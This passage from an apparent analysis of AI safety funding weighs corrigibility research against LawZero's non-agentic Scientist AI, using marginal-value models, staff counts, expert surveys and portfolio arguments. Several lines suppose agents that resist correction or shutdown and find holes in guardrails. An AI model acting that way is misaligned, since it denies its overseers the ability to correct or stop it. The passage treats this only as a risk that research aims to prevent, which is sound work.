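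A different formula applies if preventing a catastrophe takes both kinds of research. Suppose an agent that wants to avoid correction will find the holes in any guardrail, and that only a guardrail will catch some of the mistakes made by an agent that accepts correction. The benefit might then be proportional to √(s(1 − s)), which is highest when each field gets half the budget and zero if either gets nothing. A 20% share for corrigibility research would achieve 80% of the maximum benefit, and a 1% share only about 20%.

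The split is even, whichever problem is harder, because the formula assumes that a 10% increase in either field's money raises the benefit by the same percentage. If that increase raised the benefit more in one field, that field should get more than half. The truth probably lies between this formula and the additive model, because a guardrail would stop some, but not all, of the harm from an agent that resists correction.

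### What others already spend

In the model so far, the budget is all the money available for the two kinds of research. A real funder adds to what others are spending, and accounting for that spending can reverse the recommendation.

Suppose others already spend 45 units on non-agentic designs and 5 on corrigibility. The next unit is worth about 0.10/(2√45), or 0.0075, for non-agentic designs and 0.05/(2√5), or 0.0112, for corrigibility. It does about 50% more good in corrigibility research, even though non-agentic designs are twice as promising overall. Corrigibility research remains the better use of the next unit until it has 11.25 units, a quarter of what non-agentic designs have. A funder with 6 units to give should therefore put all of them there. The 20% figure is a target for total spending across all funders, so individual donors shouldn't apply it to their own budgets.

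More generally, if others spend x on non-agentic designs and y on corrigibility, the next unit should go to corrigibility when c/a is greater than √(y/x). If x is 45 and y is 5, c must be above 0.033. If c is only 0.01, the next unit should go to non-agentic designs. Because the model now starts from existing spending, a funder's best allocation under it can be to give corrigibility nothing.

The announced sums differ by a factor of roughly a thousand, which would put the threshold for c at 0.003. But they leave out most of the people who do this work. The best public count of those people is Arb Research's *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* (2025). Its figures are rough because the reviewers spent about two hours on each entry and used only public information.

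| Research area | Estimated full-time staff | Funders listed |
|---|---|---|
| Scientist AI | 1–10 | Six, including the Gates Foundation and the UK research agency ARIA |
| Corrigibility: theory of how powerful agents behave | 1–10 | None |
| Corrigibility: other | 1–10 | None |
| Guaranteed-safe AI | 10–100 | Five |
| Iterative alignment | Over 500 | Most of the industry |

Guaranteed-safe AI means systems whose outputs come with a quantitative guarantee that they meet a formal specification. LawZero also appears in that entry, so the two categories overlap. In iterative alignment, companies adjust a model by rewarding or correcting its outputs.

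By headcount, the two fields were about the same size in 2025. The corrigibility entries are also loosely defined. Their listed publications include three on the cryptography of hidden backdoors and one arguing that imitation learning is probably safe, which is closer to the case for non-agentic AI.

LawZero has since pulled ahead. It had 15 staff at its launch in June 2025, according to SiliconANGLE's *AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio launches nonprofit LawZero AI lab* (2025). That is more than the review's range, though some of them presumably did not do research. By July 2026 it had about 40. Hemmadi (2026) reported in *Ottawa will back LawZero as Bengio's research lab seeks money to expand* that in February it was raising money to grow to more than 200. Bengio expected the first $30 million to last about 18 months, or roughly $20 million a year. The Corrigibility Research Fund promised US$200,000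 for a whole year, about 1% of that.

The number of research agendas on a problem is another sign of how neglected it is. Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety's *Orthodox Problems* (2025), part of the same project, matches agendas to the problems they might help with. Six address the claim that corrigibility is "anti-natural", compared with 24 on the difficulty of specifying human values and 29 on goals that generalise badly outside training. The six include the two corrigibility entries and agent foundations, a broader theoretical programme. Eight agendas address the tendency of agents with different goals to seek the same means, such as staying switched on. These include the Scientist AI and both corrigibility entries. An agenda can involve one person or a hundred, so these counts are a better guide to where researchers have ideas than to where the money is.

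### Counting the laboratories

AI companies are the largest uncertainty in these figures. Among five large laboratories in Arb Research's review, safety teams made up less than 5% of staff at the most safety-focused and less than 1% at the least. But the companies are so big that these teams outnumber everyone else working on safety. Some of the 500 or more people working on iterative alignment train models to accept instructions to stop.

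Suppose a tenth of them, 50 people, do work that counts as corrigibility research, as do ten people outside the companies. LawZero has about 40 staff. Counting people instead of money, x is 40 and y is 60, so the next unit should go to corrigibility only if c is more than 1.22 times a. If a is 0.10, that threshold is about 0.12. A c of 0.05 is well below it, so the next unit should go to non-agentic designs. If the funder leaves out company work, y falls to 10 and the two fields tie.

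Funders should count company work to the extent that it replaces work a grant would pay for. Company work probably replaces much of what a grant would fund on shutdown on request. GPT-5.6-Sol and Fable 5 already stop almost every time a verified operator asks, so a grant for more training of that kind would mostly save their developers money. Company work replaces less in the parts of corrigibility that customers rarely notice, such as avoiding manipulation. A funder should estimate this overlap separately for each part of the field, because a single figure for "corrigibility" will misrepresent how neglected some parts are.

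Independent researchers can also do things that companies can't do credibly, such as running the same tests on several companies' models and publishing the failures. But they have less computing power and less access to model weights, so grants for large training experiments will often achieve more inside a company or in partnership with one.

### What surveys can contribute

*Expert Survey* (O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues, 2025) comes closest to providing expert opinion that could replace the invented values of a and c. Of the 515 researchers invited to rate 105 areas of AI safety and security research, 53 responded, each rating the areas they knew on a scale from 1 to 5.

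Respondents rated each area's importance by whether solving its main problems would significantly reduce the risk of severe harm from AI (more than 100 deaths or $10 billion in damage). They rated its tractability by whether another $10 million over two years would bring significant, measurable progress. The researchers multiplied the two average scores to get a measure of "promise" with a maximum of 25, and ranked the 76 areas that had enough answers.

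The area that covers Bayesian oracles, "building verifiable and robust AI architectures", ranked 45th, scoring 3.92 for importance, 3.33 for tractability and 13.06 for promise. No area is called corrigibility or shutdown. The nearest are embedded agency (how agents reason about themselves as part of the world), which ranked 59th with a promise score of 10.96, and causal incentives (what an agent's training gives it reason to do), which ranked 71st with 8.41.

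This seems to slightly favor non-agentic AI, but the evidence is thin. Only 12 people rated the architectures, and they disagreed more than the raters of any other area in the ranking. Their tractability scores averaged 3.33 with a variance of 2.97, which makes the average uncertain by about half a point in either direction. Embedded agency's tractability score was only a quarter of a point lower. A variance that large also means that some respondents rated the area very high and others very low.

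An area's ranking also depends on how the work is labeled. "Oversight and monitoring of LLM-agents" came fourth, with a promise score of 19.70 and unusually strong agreement. LawZero's guardrail is a tool for overseeing agents, so it could belong to either the 4th area or the 45th. Tests of whether agents accept shutdown would probably also rank higher under evaluation than under theory, since six of the top ten areas concern evaluating dangerous capabilities.

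O'Brien and colleagues leave neglectedness out of their score, and they point out that a two-year horizon disadvantages slow research. The fixed $10 million is also a much larger sum relative to existing funding for corrigibility research than for non-agentic AI. It would fund LawZero for half a year at the spending rate planned at its launch, but it is 50 times what the Corrigibility Research Fund promised for a year. Corrigibility research might use the first $1 million well and waste the other $9 million.

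A more recent but less specific poll, *Survey of AI safety leaders on x-risk, AGI timelines*, reports the views of 59 people who attended a 2026 summit on existential risk. Only 15% included technical safety research when asked to pick up to three fields that most needed significantly more resources. It ranked 10th of 14, while advocacy and policy work ranked highest. On average, respondents leaned slightly toward spending less on the risk of a takeover by misaligned AI (−0.14 on a scale from −2 to 2).

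That last figure is hard to interpret. One commenter pointed out that some respondents may have taken "on the current margin" to be about which areas should grow, and others to be about how to redivide a fixed total. The commenter also thought the organisers had invited people with similar views and given them memos arguing for particular priorities. An organiser replied that many attendees had probably answered before reading the memos. In any case, a low ranking for all technical research is a reason to scrutinise both options, and it doesn't favour either.

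### The portfolio argument

Even without good estimates of a and c, a funder might support both fields as a hedge. Krakovna (2017) made this argument for AI safety in general in *Portfolio Approach to AI Safety Research*. Nobody knows what advanced AI will look like, so research teams should work under different assumptions to make it more likely that at least some of those assumptions are right. By this standard, a line of work is worthwhile if it covers a reasonable assumption that others leave out. Krakovna defended MIRI's controversial research because it relied on a combination of assumptions that nobody else was exploring.

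One of the neglected assumptions on Krakovna's list was that general AI might be modular, with developers limiting what each part can do and using some parts to check others. The Scientist AI is a design of this kind, so in 2017 the argument for funding work on neglected assumptions would have favoured it. Nine years later it has government backing, so by the same argument the next grant should go to whichever reasonable assumption now gets little research.

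The value of hedging depends on how likely each project is to succeed if its assumption is true. Suppose there are two equally likely futures, and each project can work in only one of them. If a project has an 80% chance of success in its own future, two projects that bet on the same future have a 48% chance that at least one succeeds, while two that bet on different futures have an 80% chance. If each project has only a 20% chance in its own future, hedging raises the chance of at least one success only from 18% to 20%. Hedging therefore adds little when every project is unlikely to succeed even if its assumption is true, which may be the case for both non-agentic AI and corrigibility research.

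The two fields also share some assumptions, so funding both is only a partial hedge. Both need developers to adopt the results before dangerous agents are in wide use, and both need a usable definition of what it means for people to lose control of a system. If either need goes unmet, both fields will do badly. Their technical assumptions differ more. Non-agentic research assumes that a predictor trained without rewards for outcomes can become capable enough to be useful, while much corrigibility research assumes that a disposition instilled in training will hold in new situations. These assumptions could fail independently, so funding both fields gives some protection if one of them fails.

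The comparison with investment can also mislead. Private investors diversify because they dislike risk, so they accept a lower average return in exchange for a steadier one. A funder who wants to make a catastrophe as unlikely as possible has no reason to do the same. Supporting both fields still makes sense when returns fall as a field grows, or when one may succeed where the other fails. Krakovna's argument supports having somebody work on each reasonable approach, but it doesn't establish how many people should work on each.

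### Spending now or after the 2027 demonstrations

LawZero plans to show its first products in 2027, so a funder could hold money back until it sees the results. The funder can use the model to estimate roughly how much waiting is worth.

Suppose the demonstrations have a 40% chance of going well. If they do, the chance that the non-agentic design works rises from 0.4 to 0.7, and if they don't, it falls to 0.2. (The average is still 0.4.) The funder's best share for corrigibility research is then about 8% after good results, when a is 0.175, and 50% after bad results, when a is 0.05.

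Yet knowing the result beforehand would raise the expected benefit only from 0.112 to 0.115, or about 3%, because a moderately wrong split reduces the benefit so little. If a year's delay lowers the value of research by more than 3%, waiting is a mistake. The median respondent in *Survey of AI safety leaders on x-risk, AGI timelines* gave a 50% chance that by 2033 AI will be able to do more than 90% of the jobs in the 2025 economy better and more cheaply than people. That leaves perhaps seven years for the research, so losing one would probably lower its value by more than 3%. A funder who gives every year can avoid the choice by spending this year's money now and changing the split when LawZero reports.

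Shorter forecasts also change a and c. The full Scientist AI has to pass its demonstrations, attract billions of dollars, complete training from scratch and then win customers. If agents become dangerous before all that can happen, the chance of sufficient adoption might fall from 0.25 to 0.125. Then a would equal c, and each field should get half the budget. A corrigibility method that fits into existing training could reach products faster, but a new theory of preferences could take as long as the Scientist AI. Short forecasts are therefore a reason to fund guardrails, training methods and tests over the more ambitious work in either field.

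A research field is hard to restart after a pause, especially one with perhaps ten or twenty people outside the companies. If grants for corrigibility research stopped for two years, many of the newcomers would take other jobs, and a funder who returned after disappointing news from LawZero would have to train their replacements. A missed grant would endanger LawZero less, because Canada and Germany have made a large commitment to it. A funder therefore has some reason to keep supporting small corrigibility projects while waiting for evidence, as long as the people in them are good enough to be worth keeping.

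### People and shared work

The memos for the 2026 summit broadly agreed that the field is shorter of talent than of funding. The first round of corrigibility grants is consistent with this, since Harms received far more applications than promising ones. When good people are scarce, extra money for either field may mostly raise salaries or fund weaker projects. That money might do more if it were spent on training researchers, or on paying an experienced person to supervise five beginners.

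For someone choosing a career, a field's average returns matter less than how much that person could get done in it. Suppose a unit of work on non-agentic designs is worth twice as much as a unit on corrigibility. A philosopher who specialises in preferences and would get three times as much done in corrigibility research as in non-agentic work would do more good by staying in corrigibility. A machine-learning engineer who would be equally productive in both would do more good working on non-agentic designs at LawZero. LawZero mainly needs people who can build and train large models, while corrigibility research has roles for decision theorists and people who design tests. Moving everyone to the field with the higher average would therefore waste some people's skills.

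Some researchers fit under both corrigibility and non-agentic AI. Arb Research lists Michael Cohen under corrigibility, but he also co-wrote the paper that proposed the Scientist AI and the one on the Bayesian harm bound.

Individual projects can also serve both fields, such as defining loss of control or testing for interference with shutdown. Suppose a dollar of shared work advances each field by a fraction f of what a dollar of specialised work would. If the two fields have equal marginal returns, shared work does more good per dollar when f is above 0.5. In the example with 45 units and 5, where the next unit does 1.5 times as much good in corrigibility as in non-agentic AI, f has to be above 0.6. A precise definition of interference with oversight could plausibly reach that threshold. A general conference on AI safety probably wouldn't, even though it would be useful to both fields.

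### Common errors

Several mistakes can move the answer further than any reasonable disagreement about the science.

- Treating the two fields as exclusive. Funding every application that Harms did not set aside on a first reading would have cost about $750,000, which is less than half of one percent of what Canada and Germany have committed to LawZero. A large funder could pay for all of it and barely notice the difference in its grants for non-agentic AI.

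- Counting adoption risk on one side only. In the model, both approaches have a one in four chance that enough developers use them. If a funder forgets this for corrigibility, c becomes 0.2 and its best share jumps from 20% to 80%. If the funder forgets it for non-agentic designs instead, a becomes 0.4 and the share falls to about 1.5%.

- Holding the two to different standards. It is easy to require that a corrigibility method hold for a superintelligence, while counting a guardrail as a success if it stops an agent from deleting a database. Either standard is reasonable, but a and c must refer to the same harm, from agents of the same capability, over the same years.

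- Judging a grant by the value of the field. Bengio's work could turn out to be the more important of the two and still have little use for another $100,000. The funder should ask both organisations what they would do with the money that they can't do now, and be suspicious of an answer that only describes the field's importance.

- Treating announced money as money spent. Existing spending in the model should mean what researchers will actually use during the period of the grant, which may be far less than the maximum that Canada and Germany have promised.

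- Assuming that money cut from one field will reach the other. A foundation that ends its corrigibility grants may spend the savings on advocacy or biosecurity, and a researcher who loses a grant may take a job making AI more capable. The comparison should be with where the money and the people would really go.
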